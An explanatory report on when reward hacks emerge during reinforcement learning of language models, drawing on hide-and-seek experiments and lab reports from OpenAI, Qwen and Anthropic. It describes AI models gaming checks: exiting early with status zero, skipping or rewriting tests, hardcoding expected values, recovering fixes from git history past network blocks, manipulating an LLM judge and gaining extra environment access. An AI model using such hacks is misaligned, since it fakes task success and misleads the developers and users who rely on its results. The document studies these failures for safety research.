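# Late-emerging reward hacks in reinforcement learning of language models

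## What is a reward hack, and what does it mean for one to emerge late?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scoring procedure has a flaw, behaviour that exploits the flaw can score as well as behaviour that performs the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with the standard example of a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

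Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and these models also exploit flaws in the reward. Some developers report that certain hacks appeared only late in training. If they are right, finding no problems in the first half of a training run is weak evidence that none will appear in the second.

### One task through the training loop

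Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has trained on a lot of text and can write code of uneven quality. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Running the same prompt twice usually produces two different programs, and the training algorithm uses the differences between them to update the model.

In an invented task, the prompt asks for a Python function, `second_largest(numbers)`, that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The training environment has three tests, which check that `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2, `[5, 5, 4]` gives 4, and `[-1, -7]` gives −7. A script runs the tests and checks the exit status, the number a program returns to the operating system when it stops. Zero conventionally means success, so the script records a score of 1 if the status is zero and 0 otherwise.

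The policy makes sixteen complete attempts, called rollouts. In twelve, the program sorts the list and takes the second item from the end, so it fails because it returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 4. In three, the program removes duplicates before sorting and passes all three tests. In the remaining rollout, the file begins with `sys.exit(0)`, which stops the whole process with status zero. Python runs that line as soon as the tests load the file, so no test executes, and the script records a 1.

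Then comes the update. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, a rollout's score matters only by comparison with the other attempts at the same task. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, approximate the comparison as

a = (q − μ) / σ

where q is the rollout's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Here μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so the four passing rollouts get +1.73 each and the twelve failures −0.58. The algorithm changes the model's weights slightly, so that text from rollouts with a positive value becomes likelier and text from the others less likely. One such change, from one batch of rollouts, is a training step. In the default set-up of Deng and colleagues a step covers 16 tasks with 16 rollouts each, 256 rollouts in all, and a run lasts a few hundred steps.

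The exit line gets the same +1.73 as the three honest programs, but it also works on tasks where removing duplicates is no use. Suppose another task in the batch is so hard that fifteen attempts fail, and the sixteenth passes by opening with the exit line. That rollout gets +3.87 because it is the only one that scores above the average.

### What counts as a hack

The score of 1 or 0 in this example is a proxy reward, meaning the score that training uses, as distinct from what the designers want. A reward hack is a behaviour that earns high reward through a flaw in the tests, grader or environment, without doing the intended task. The twelve failed programs are not hacks, since they are bad code that correctly received a low score.

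*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where a program can check whether a rollout meets the definition. The model gets an arithmetic puzzle (combine these numbers to reach this target) in one file and its test in another, and it may rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test returns True. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle under the original rules. A hack is any rollout with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0. The model can hack by making the test always return True or by changing the target to a number it can already reach.

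Few environments allow such a clean count. In large frontier environments, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, the true reward takes a lot of computation and judgment to determine. Experimenters therefore have to choose what counts as a hack, and their choices differ. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) counts a rollout as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones, which excludes partly correct programs that pass the weak tests. In one of their two environments, where the model can supply its own test function, Deng and colleagues also count rigged tests that fail to earn the reward and correct programs submitted with a rigged test. The hacking rates in the two papers therefore measure slightly different things.

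Hacks also differ in how many tasks they work on. The exit line is a systemic hack, one that works in nearly every training environment. A program that recognises the three test lists and returns three stored answers is a problem-specific hack, which does not work on other tasks. The distinction comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues on hacks that a frontier model found during training. Their two systemic hacks were an early exit much like the invented one and an exception, `raise SkipTest`, that made the testing framework skip the tests. The problem-specific hacks included reading the expected values out of the test files and decompiling leftover files that contained the reference solution. A systemic hack can earn reward on almost every task in the batch, and according to the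 OpenAI team, training reinforces such a hack quickly once it has emerged.

### How a better score can mean worse work

Skalse and colleagues gave the idea its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the return of a policy π under the proxy, that is, the total reward it earns on average (with later rewards discounted), and let J₂(π) be its return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there exist policies π and π′ such that

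J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. Suppose the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. If the owner instead rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because the two rewards then never rank two policies in opposite orders.

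The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may toss a coin to decide what to clean. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that in finite environments, over the set of all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A language model usually picks each word at random from a distribution, so it is closer to the robot that tosses a coin.

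This result shows only that a bad trade exists somewhere among the possible policies. It doesn't give the size of the loss. It also assumes nothing about the path that training takes, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether a run will reach the bad trade early, late or never.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking by a threshold on the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true return than some reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. This definition works well for judging a whole reward function, but less well for finding when hacking starts, because a final policy that cheats on a tenth of its tasks would pass if it solved many more of the rest than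 the original model did. For that, one has to count the rollouts in which the model cheats.

### Three meanings of "late"

A hack can emerge late within a single run. For example, the policy might not use it at step 20 but use it all the time at step 200, with the same model, tasks and grader. This kind of lateness is the main subject here. The best evidence for it is a curve showing the share of hacked rollouts at each step of one run.

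A hack can also be late in the sense that it appears only in later models or with larger training budgets. The OpenAI team write that, anecdotally, agents discovered more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as the company scaled up reinforcement learning. This remark covers a research programme over many months, so it is compatible with a new model using a new hack from its first training step because it started out more capable than its predecessors.

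Lastly, a hack can be late in the sense that it appears after the honest solution, however long that takes. Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against flawed tests and scored it separately on complete ones. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12 as hacking displaced honest solutions. Meanwhile, the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern from older experiments, in which the true and proxy rewards rise together before the true reward collapses and the proxy keeps climbing.

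Hacking does not always begin after a period of honest work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems in which the model could overwrite the test function. In many rollouts, the models tried to do this from the first step, but failed. Between roughly steps 10 and 25 they went back to trying to solve the problems properly, with little success, and a working version of the hack took over only after about step 25. The pattern held for both models across five random seeds. This hack is hard to classify as early or late, because the successful form followed a period of honest work, but the attempts began at the first step and 25 steps is a short time.

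### Putting a date on it

Talk of a late hack needs a date, and the convention here is the one that Deng and colleagues use. Let H_t be the share of rollouts that hack at training step t. The onset is

t50 = min{t : H_t ≥ 0.5},

the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. It is not the first step at which any rollout hacks, nor the step at which somebody notices. An invented run with 256 rollouts per step shows how far apart these can lie. The last column gives the chance that an engineer who reads 20 of the 256 rollouts, picked at random, sees at least one hack.

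| Training step | Hacked rollouts | H_t | Chance of seeing one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 150 | 3 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 200 | 13 | 5.1% | 66% |
| 220 | 51 | 19.9% | 99% |
| 236 | 128 | 50.0% | nearly 100% |

Suppose she reads 20 rollouts every fifty steps, finds nothing at step 150 and finds the exit line at step 200. The first hack is then at step 40, the first detected hack at step 200, and t50 at step 236. If she had read only five rollouts each time, she would probably have missed the hack at step 200 and found it at step 250, after onset. In either case, her colleagues would hear that a hack had appeared late in training. Its spread and her discovery of it did come late, but the hack first occurred at step 40, about 10,000 rollouts into the run.

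Real runs show similar gaps. Beigi and colleagues show a trace in which their model, at step 40, returns an object that compares as equal to anything, so that every equality test passes. They date sustained hacking to about step 164, using a different rule that requires a hacking rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. The rate was still about 40% around step 180, so t50 for the same model must be later still. The date also depends on how the hack is detected. OpenAI's researchers spotted the early-exit hack at the same time as their automated monitor, a separate model that reads rollouts and flags suspected hacking, but the monitor caught the skipped tests before they did. Once people know what to look for, they can also search old rollouts for the telltale string, as the OpenAI team did for both hacks, and this can move the first date earlier.

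A threshold can also miss a hack that falls just short of it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments in which the AI company secretly rewarded a model for using an arbitrary word. When the word was "Tuesday", the share of outputs containing it rose from 0.16% to 47.7% at step 100, where the run ended. By the definition above, this run has no onset, even though the curve clearly shows the hack emerging. Reports of an onset should therefore include the curve and the length of the run. They should also include repeat runs where practical, since Deng and colleagues found that onset varies between runs of the same recipe.

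A well-known late exploit in reinforcement learning comes from a game of hide-and-seek between teams of simulated agents. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how, after 380 million episodes, each a complete game, the seekers began to ride on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelter. The simulated physics allowed this, but the researchers had not expected it. Late reward hacks in language models can look like the same phenomenon. Whether they are depends on whether the hacks really emerge late or mostly just get noticed late, and on whether those that do emerge late are the same kind of thing as the seekers' exploit.

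## How did staged exploits emerge in simulated multi-agent games?

For their 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, Baker and colleagues built an arena in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and a new layout of immovable walls and rooms. Agents can move, turn, grab the nearest object in front of them, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

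Each episode lasts 240 timesteps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. At each later timestep, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. A hider can therefore earn at most 144 per episode. Agents also lose 10 for straying too far outside the play area. Moving a box or ramp affects the reward only if it changes who can see whom.

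The agents learned by self-play, in which the two teams trained against each other and improved together. Their neural networks started from random weights, with no examples of human play, so the agents moved aimlessly in the first games. In the main runs, all the agents shared one set of weights, but each acted only on what it could observe. The researchers ran the training three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

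### The six stages and their dates

| Stage | What the agents learn to do | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase hiders, who run away | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
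| Box surfing | Seekers ride on a box to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The other figures come from Baker and colleagues, but they are not exact either. The intervals in their paper add up to 110 million episodes for ramp defence, but elsewhere in it the default model takes 132.3 million. The paper plots the three runs separately but gives one figure per stage.

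These dates also don't measure the same thing as the onset t50 of a reward hack. The researchers identified the stages by watching games and tracking how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked, not by the share of episodes in which a strategy appeared. So box surfing became an established strategy at roughly 380 million episodes, but some seeker may have found it by chance much earlier.

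### How each strategy changes the other team's problem

Baker and colleagues attribute the sequence to an autocurriculum. The term comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), which defines it as a sequence of challenges that learners generate for themselves by adapting to one another. A challenge here means a change in how much a policy is worth compared with the alternatives. The paper gives the example of a solitary version of the board game Go, in which one player places stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places stones in the way, there is practically always more to learn.

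In hide-and-seek, a seeker at the chasing stage has little use for a ramp, because the hiders are out in the open. Once the hiders learn to lock themselves into a fort, chasing earns the seeker −1 at every timestep. Dragging a ramp to the wall now leads to more reward, although neither the ramp nor the reward has changed. When seekers learn to do this, hiders lose reward by leaving a ramp unguarded, whereas before they had no reason to touch one. After the hiders learn to lock both ramps at the edge of the arena, the seekers are stuck again, and any other way over the wall becomes useful.

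This account explains the order of the stages well, but it explains less of the long wait for box surfing. The hiders had learned ramp defence by about 110 million episodes, and the seekers took some 270 million more to get around it by box surfing, at about 380 million. They were presumably searching for a solution that random variation rarely produces. The appendix to the hide-and-seek paper describes tool use in general as a hard exploration problem, because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward.

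A direct test of the autocurriculum would freeze the hiders at an early stage and check whether the seekers still learned to surf. Baker and colleagues report a looser comparison, with agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states instead of for competing. According to OpenAI's blog post on the experiment, these agents moved objects around in a seemingly undirected way, whereas the competing agents built shelters. This supports the claim that competition gave the agents a reason to use tools, but it does not show how much of the delay before any particular strategy appeared was due to the opponents.

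Competition doesn't guarantee progress, either. Leibo and colleagues point out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, learners can cycle through the same few strategies forever, and that agents which forget how to beat old opponents can fall back into similar cycles. Even in hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues expected that their arena, as built, would not produce a seventh strategy.

### Why box surfing works

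At the start of the fifth stage, the hiders are inside a closed shelter, both ramps are locked far away, and the boxes are too tall to climb from the floor. But a seeker can still walk up a locked ramp. It drags a loose box next to the ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, then grabs the box and moves. The box slides across the floor with the seeker on top, and when it reaches the shelter, the seeker jumps in.

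The simulation's movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground, and nothing gets an equal push the other way. Grabbing a box binds the agent to it, so an agent standing on a box it has grabbed can move both. A person standing on a crate can push themselves forward only by pushing the crate backward, so the two forces cancel and the crate stays where it is. The flaw isn't visible when an agent is on the floor, because the movement looks like ordinary walking.

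The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because locking the ramps away seemed to leave the seekers with no tools. According to Quanta Magazine, the first four strategies did not surprise them, but box surfing did. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker, the paper's first author, told the magazine.

### Which behaviours were exploits?

Of the six strategies, only box surfing depends on a quirk in the simulated physics. Four others (forts, ramp use and the two defences) use the objects in ways the simulation was meant to allow, and the opening stage doesn't need objects. The agents also found other quirks that are not among the six stages.

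In the first versions of the game, the arena had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, recounts that hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The hide-and-seek team patched the exploit by enclosing the arena and adding the penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues write that hiders using the exploit would always win, but Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that without the penalty hiders learned in rare cases to run endlessly with a box.

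The hiders also found they could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which removed it from the game permanently. Packt Hub adds that seekers could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. None of these accounts includes a training date, so box surfing is the only physics exploit in the main game with a published training date.

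Running away behind a wall takes little more skill than grabbing and moving, and it emerged in early builds. The researchers removed it before the published runs, and an exploit that survives such patching is likely to be harder to find. Part of box surfing's delay may therefore come from the patches rather than from the learning process.

Box surfing also fits the definition of a reward hack imperfectly, because the seekers who use it do find the hiders. Dharna and colleagues classify it as exploiting a weakness in the environment and separate it from cases where the score itself rewards the wrong thing. They add that the endless running could fit either category, since the patch changed both the arena and the reward.

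### What the timing depended on

The sequence needed a lot of experience in each update. The default batch held 64,000 chunks of play, each ten consecutive timesteps long, and the network had 1.6 million parameters. With this set-up, the agents reached ramp defence, the fourth stage, in 34 hours. At the same speed, 380 million episodes would take about four days. Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks barely changed the number of episodes needed for ramp defence, but Baker and colleagues write that runs with 16,000 and 8,000 "never converged". According to OpenAI's more cautious blog post, those runs never reached the fourth stage in the allotted number of episodes, so they might have reached it with more. The comparison stops at ramp defence, so it does not show whether a larger batch would make box surfing appear earlier.

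The later stages also required a value network that could see the whole arena during training, including objects hidden from the agent. This second network predicts future reward and helps the algorithm judge which actions turned out better than expected. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent could see, the run never got past ramp use on the same computing budget.

The number of stages that emerged also depended on how varied the arena was. With one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes, all six stages still emerged, as long as the walls and starting positions stayed random. Without walls, full-sized teams with a random set of boxes reached four stages. One-agent teams without walls reached only two, and when starting positions were random, their hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. An engineer testing one of the arenas without walls would have seen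 no box surfing, even though the movement action had the same flaw.

The reward curve would not have reliably shown when new skills emerged in any of these runs. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues warn that a team can discover a new skill without its reward going up. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned surf defence, probably because one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock every box. Box surfing showed up in the movement statistics only as a slight increase in how far boxes moved after the preparation phase.

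*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) measures more clearly how self-play can hide a change, using a two-player game. At episode 8,000 the trained agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. By episode 12,000 it won only 21.6%, because each agent had specialised in countering the other. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the training results alone did not reveal the collapse. The agent had not found an exploit in this case.

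### Evidence from other games

The evidence that agents go through several rounds of legitimate strategy before exploiting the simulator at a known point in training comes mainly from this one experiment and its three runs. The closest other case is in the same paper. Baker and colleagues tried a variant in which seekers collect food pellets and hiders protect them, hoping the hiders would build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders instead learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still frozen in the preparation phase, and to wall them in with boxes.

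The researchers write that this behaviour completely surprised them. As with box surfing, the hiders earned reward in a way the designers had not foreseen, but the trap needs no error in the physics, only a rule that lets one team push opponents who cannot move. The paper measures training in samples for this variant and in episodes for the main game, so the timings of the two exploits cannot be compared directly. Within the variant, the timing depended on a penalty that hiders normally received for going near the walls after the preparation phase. The trap emerged after 35 billion samples when the researchers removed this penalty, and after 140 billion, four times as many, when they applied it throughout the episode.

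Later work has not reproduced the box-surfing result. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, trained flying agents on a series of increasingly difficult levels. They left out ramps because the agents could fly over walls, which also removed the route to box surfing. Their hiders learned to build shelters after about 2.3 million steps, and they present this as a large improvement on 25 million steps in the original. But the original figure is 25 million episodes, or about 6 billion timesteps.

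In *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider and one seeker that start with general knowledge and keep written playbooks also come to use tools. The paper cautions against using its figures to compare learning speed directly with the 2019 experiment. Neither study tests whether a simulator exploit appears late when agents train from scratch.

It is easier to find exploits reported without the point in training when they emerged. Dharna and colleagues collected two from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. The designers at first rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that grow back. The agents learned to let an enemy's shield recover and then hit it again. In experiments without this reward, agents learned to run outside the area the training software controlled, where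 the game's built-in program took over and fought competently for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalled that rewards were going up and the team thought training was on track until they looked at what the agents were doing. His account does not include how far into training that was.

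## What have laboratories reported from their own training runs?

Bowen Baker, who led the hide-and-seek experiment, is also the first author of OpenAI's 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models. The agent in that paper was a model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, and OpenAI had nothing more capable at the time. Its tasks resembled the invented `second_largest` task, except that it had to add a feature to a whole codebase so that all the unit tests passed. During training, Baker and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read the rollouts and flag any that looked like cheating.

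### Two systemic hacks at OpenAI

The early exit and the skipped tests each spread to nearly every training environment. Once the team noticed a hack, engineers patched the bugs that allowed it, and its rate soon collapsed. The researchers also searched old rollouts for both hacks, which let them plot how often each occurred during training. These curves are the best evidence about timing in the developers' reports discussed here, because they don't depend on when someone noticed the hacks.

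This is still weak evidence that the hack emerged late, because the written account gives no step or rollout count for either rise. The curve also covers only what the search strings match, so it would miss any cases where the agent ended the process with a different command.

The patches make the timing harder to interpret. In a hypothetical group of sixteen rollouts on one task, fifteen exit early and one skips the tests. All sixteen score 1, so none is above average and GRPO reinforces none of them. If engineers then patch the exit bug, the fifteen exits in the next such group score 0, the mean drops to 0.06, and the rollout that skips the tests gets an advantage of +3.87. Training now strongly reinforces skipping the tests, although the policy is no better at it than before.

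OpenAI's run may have gone differently, but engineers who patch hacks as they find them should expect new ones to spread later in the run, including some that the policy could have produced much earlier. When those hacks appear depends partly on when engineers patched the previous one.

The monitor's flags also came in smaller spikes. When the researchers read the flagged rollouts, they often found the agent exploiting one poorly protected task. Where the tests covered little of the code, it wrote stubs, functions that have the right name but don't do what they are supposed to do. In one rollout it wrote that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard, and it considered making a function called `verify` always return true. Elsewhere it created its own version of pandas, a data-handling library, to replace the library's checking functions. It also edited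 other libraries that the tests relied on, which got around a rule against editing the tests.

The timing of these spikes is hard to interpret. A hack that works on only one task can't appear until that task comes up in training, so a spike near the end of a run could just reflect the order of the tasks.

Baker and colleagues report anecdotally that hacks became more complex as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning. Patching could produce some of this pattern even if the models were no better at hacking, because engineers tend to find and fix simple hacks first, so the hacks that remain are more likely to be complex. Baker and colleagues also worry that fixing only the bugs their monitor finds might push the model toward hacks that the monitor misses, although they had seen no evidence of this.

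### Qwen3-Coder-Next and the hidden fix

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) claims more directly that reward hacks emerged late. The team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained a coding model that has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. One stage of training was reinforcement learning on real software repairs.

The team built many of these tasks from pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and each of these fixed a bug. The team split each one into the buggy code, the fix, and the tests that check whether the bug is fixed. The agent got the buggy code and could run commands on it for many turns. Its reward depended mainly on whether it had completed the task by the end.

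The weakness of this set-up is that the fix already exists. Programmers track changes to a project with a tool called git, and a careless copy of the project includes changes made after the date of the bug. The agent can then find the fix with the command `git log --all` and copy it. The Qwen Team knew of this leak from earlier work and took the standard precautions of removing the project's remotes (stored addresses of online copies), branches and tags (labels that can lead to later changes).

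The team writes that "many new ways of reward hacking emerge" during later RL stages. Agents used `git remote add` to reconnect the project to GitHub, or downloaded its history with `git clone`, `curl` or similar tools. The team knew of no earlier report of this behaviour.

Turning off the network would have stopped these hacks, but the agents also needed it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, the team added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a repository and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. When a command is blocked, the agent receives a message that the action is prohibited. After inspecting rollouts by hand, the team concluded that the improved blocker had "effectively eliminated" the hacking, but didn't say how many rollouts it inspected. The rule checks each command separately, so an agent could in principle save the link to a file and use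 it in a later command.

The team doesn't give a training step for the "later" stages. It compares training with and without the blocker, but the figure's caption describes the curves as performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Copied fixes also pass the tests, so performance alone can't show when the copying began. If the team kept the rollouts from the run without the blocker, it could count how many commands the blocker's rule would have stopped at each training step, much as OpenAI's researchers searched for their two hacks.

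Even without that count, it is plausible that the hack emerged late, because reconnecting a project to GitHub and finding the right change takes more steps than reading an existing log. In the run with the blocker, the average rollout also grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. If rollouts grew similarly without the blocker, agents had increasingly many chances to try a git command. The team links the hack to the model's increasing capability, which may be right, but longer rollouts would also help explain it.

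The late hacks were new ways to recover the fix, but agents had already taken simpler shortcuts earlier in the project. The Qwen Team used other agents to build the environments and their checking scripts, and some of these agents took superficial shortcuts around verification. The team had to filter out checking scripts that didn't work.

A hack that emerges late in one model could be present from the start in another model trained to imitate it. The model that learned these repairs was one of several specialists, and the team later trained a single final model to reproduce their abilities. If the specialist had still been copying fixes from GitHub, the final model could have learned to do the same before any reinforcement learning of its own.

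### Late detection in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and known problems. In it, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes wrote code for particular test cases. Usually this code returned the expected values directly, but the model also changed tests to match its program's output. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

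User testing had missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use. Automated classifiers, programs that sort transcripts by the behaviour they contain, found it in training transcripts. Anthropic then made it less frequent before launch but didn't eliminate it. The system card doesn't say when the behaviour began.

Anthropic returned to the case about eighteen months later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), writing that it did not detect the model's tendency to hack until late in training. The model could still have been hacking for most of the run. Anthropic also writes that it has been building tools to monitor what models learn in reinforcement learning since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Perhaps the model began hacking early, before Anthropic had the tools to detect it.

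The hack tended to come late within each attempt. According to the system card, the model typically tried several general solutions, ran the tests and looked for errors. It wrote special cases only after repeated failures, and sometimes acknowledged them in a code comment.

Anthropic describes a similar sequence in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. During early internal use, another language model judged its work on a coding task and could reject it. After several rejections, some justified and one caused by a software error, an early version of Mythos Preview wrote text meant to manipulate the judge into accepting the work. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such cases.

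If a model hacks only after several failures, a limit on the number of turns can hide the behaviour and make it hard to tell when the hack emerged. Raising the limit halfway through training could then make the hacking rate jump, even if the model would have hacked just as readily earlier with more turns.

### Three days of training that Anthropic discarded

In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview and discarded three days of reinforcement learning. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding one disclaimer after another.

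Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, from before the model had learned this behaviour, then changed the environments and resumed training. If Anthropic checked the saved copy carefully, the behaviour must have developed within about three days of training. None of the other developers' statements discussed here limits a hack's appearance to such a short period. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the whole run was or where the three days fell within it, so they could have come near the beginning.

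After OpenAI patched a hack, it continued training the same model, and its researchers could watch the hack's rate fall. Anthropic instead went back to a checkpoint and discarded the weights that had learned the hack, so the final model's training does not include those three days. The rollback also makes it impossible to know whether the notes would have spread to half of the rollouts, as the definition of onset requires, or faded without intervention.

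The system card for Mythos Preview appeared about two months later. Its section on monitoring during training doesn't mention the discarded days. The omission is defensible because the card describes the released model, which came from the earlier checkpoint. But the omitted episode is more useful than much of the section for learning when hacks emerge.

### Rates without a time course

Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of Mythos Preview's training, used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise them and had researchers review the results. The most notable hack was getting around network restrictions to download data that gave the model a shortcut to the solution. Anthropic found attempts at this in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes, the model gained more access to its computing environment than the task was supposed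 to allow, for example by opening a command line from an interface meant only for clicking and typing.

These figures combine episodes from different points in training, so they don't show whether a hack emerged late. A success rate of 0.01% could mean that the model succeeded once in every 10,000 episodes throughout training. It could also mean that the model never succeeded in the first nine tenths of training, then succeeded once in every 1,000 episodes in the last tenth.

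Breaking the figures down by period would help only a little if they come from the sampled transcripts alone. A rate of 0.01% in a sample of 300,000 gives 30 successes, or an average of three in each of ten periods, and counts that small vary widely by chance. The 0.2% rate for gaining extra access would give about 60 cases per period, enough to reveal a large change.

A claim that a hack was absent earlier in training also depends on the monitoring having worked at that time. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report on Mythos Preview that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. These errors don't necessarily mean the rates are wrong, but they are some reason to be cautious about what the monitoring missed.

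### When hacks outpaced the fixes

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and people had to make the final decision on every environment that the automated review flagged. The company writes that hacks and faulty configurations began to outpace its ability to filter or fix them.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacks, broken tasks and configuration errors, and restored them only after repairs. Anthropic also reports that some flawed environments stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

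The backlog could have grown even if models didn't discover more hacks as training went on. Suppose a company adds 100 environments a week, 10 of which have flaws, and its staff can repair 8 a week. After ten weeks, 20 flawed environments are waiting for repair, even if the model is no better at exploiting them than it was at the start. Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement at the beginning of their paper to make a similar point, presenting review and repair as a bottleneck that remains after developers have detected the hacks.

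The growing supply of environments suggests one reason a hack might appear late. If a developer adds a flawed environment halfway through a run, the model cannot exploit the flaw before then. Deng and colleagues found in their experiments that changing only the order of the tasks can considerably change when a hack begins. A developer that reports a late hack would therefore also need to report when the vulnerable tasks entered training.

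In a later assessment of incidents in which Claude had gained access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic writes that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. This agrees with OpenAI's anecdotal remark. However, Mythos Preview hacked somewhat less often than Anthropic's previous models on coding tasks with no honest solution. Newer models may therefore hack less often and still find hacks that are harder to prevent. Neither observation shows when in a training run a hack emerges.

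### Single runs and selective reports

Each onset in these reports comes from a single training run, and the hack might have appeared at a different point if the run had been repeated. Deng and colleagues estimated this variation for small models. For each of eight training recipes, they had ten runs that differed only in random seed. They repeatedly used five runs to predict the median onset in the other five, and the predictions were off by about 24% on average. A single run of a much larger model is an even weaker basis for prediction, particularly when engineers change the environments during the run.

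Developers also choose which hacks to describe. A flaw that a model exploits within the first few steps is probably easy to notice, and engineers may fix it during setup. Such a hack is less likely to appear in a technical report than one that got past the standard protections. The hide-and-seek team likewise removed the endless running before the runs it published. Developers' reports may therefore make hacks seem to emerge later, on average, than they do.

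Of the laboratories below, only the Qwen Team claims that new hacks emerged late in a run, and it states this without giving a step number.

| Report | Hack | Stated timing | Evidence for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, OpenAI's frontier run | Early exit and skipped tests | During the run, with no step count in the written account | Measured curve from one run, which patches interrupted |
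| Baker and colleagues, same run | Problem-specific hacks | Spikes during the run | Monitor flags, with some rollouts read by hand |
| Baker and colleagues, OpenAI's wider experience | More complex hacks | As OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning | Anecdote |
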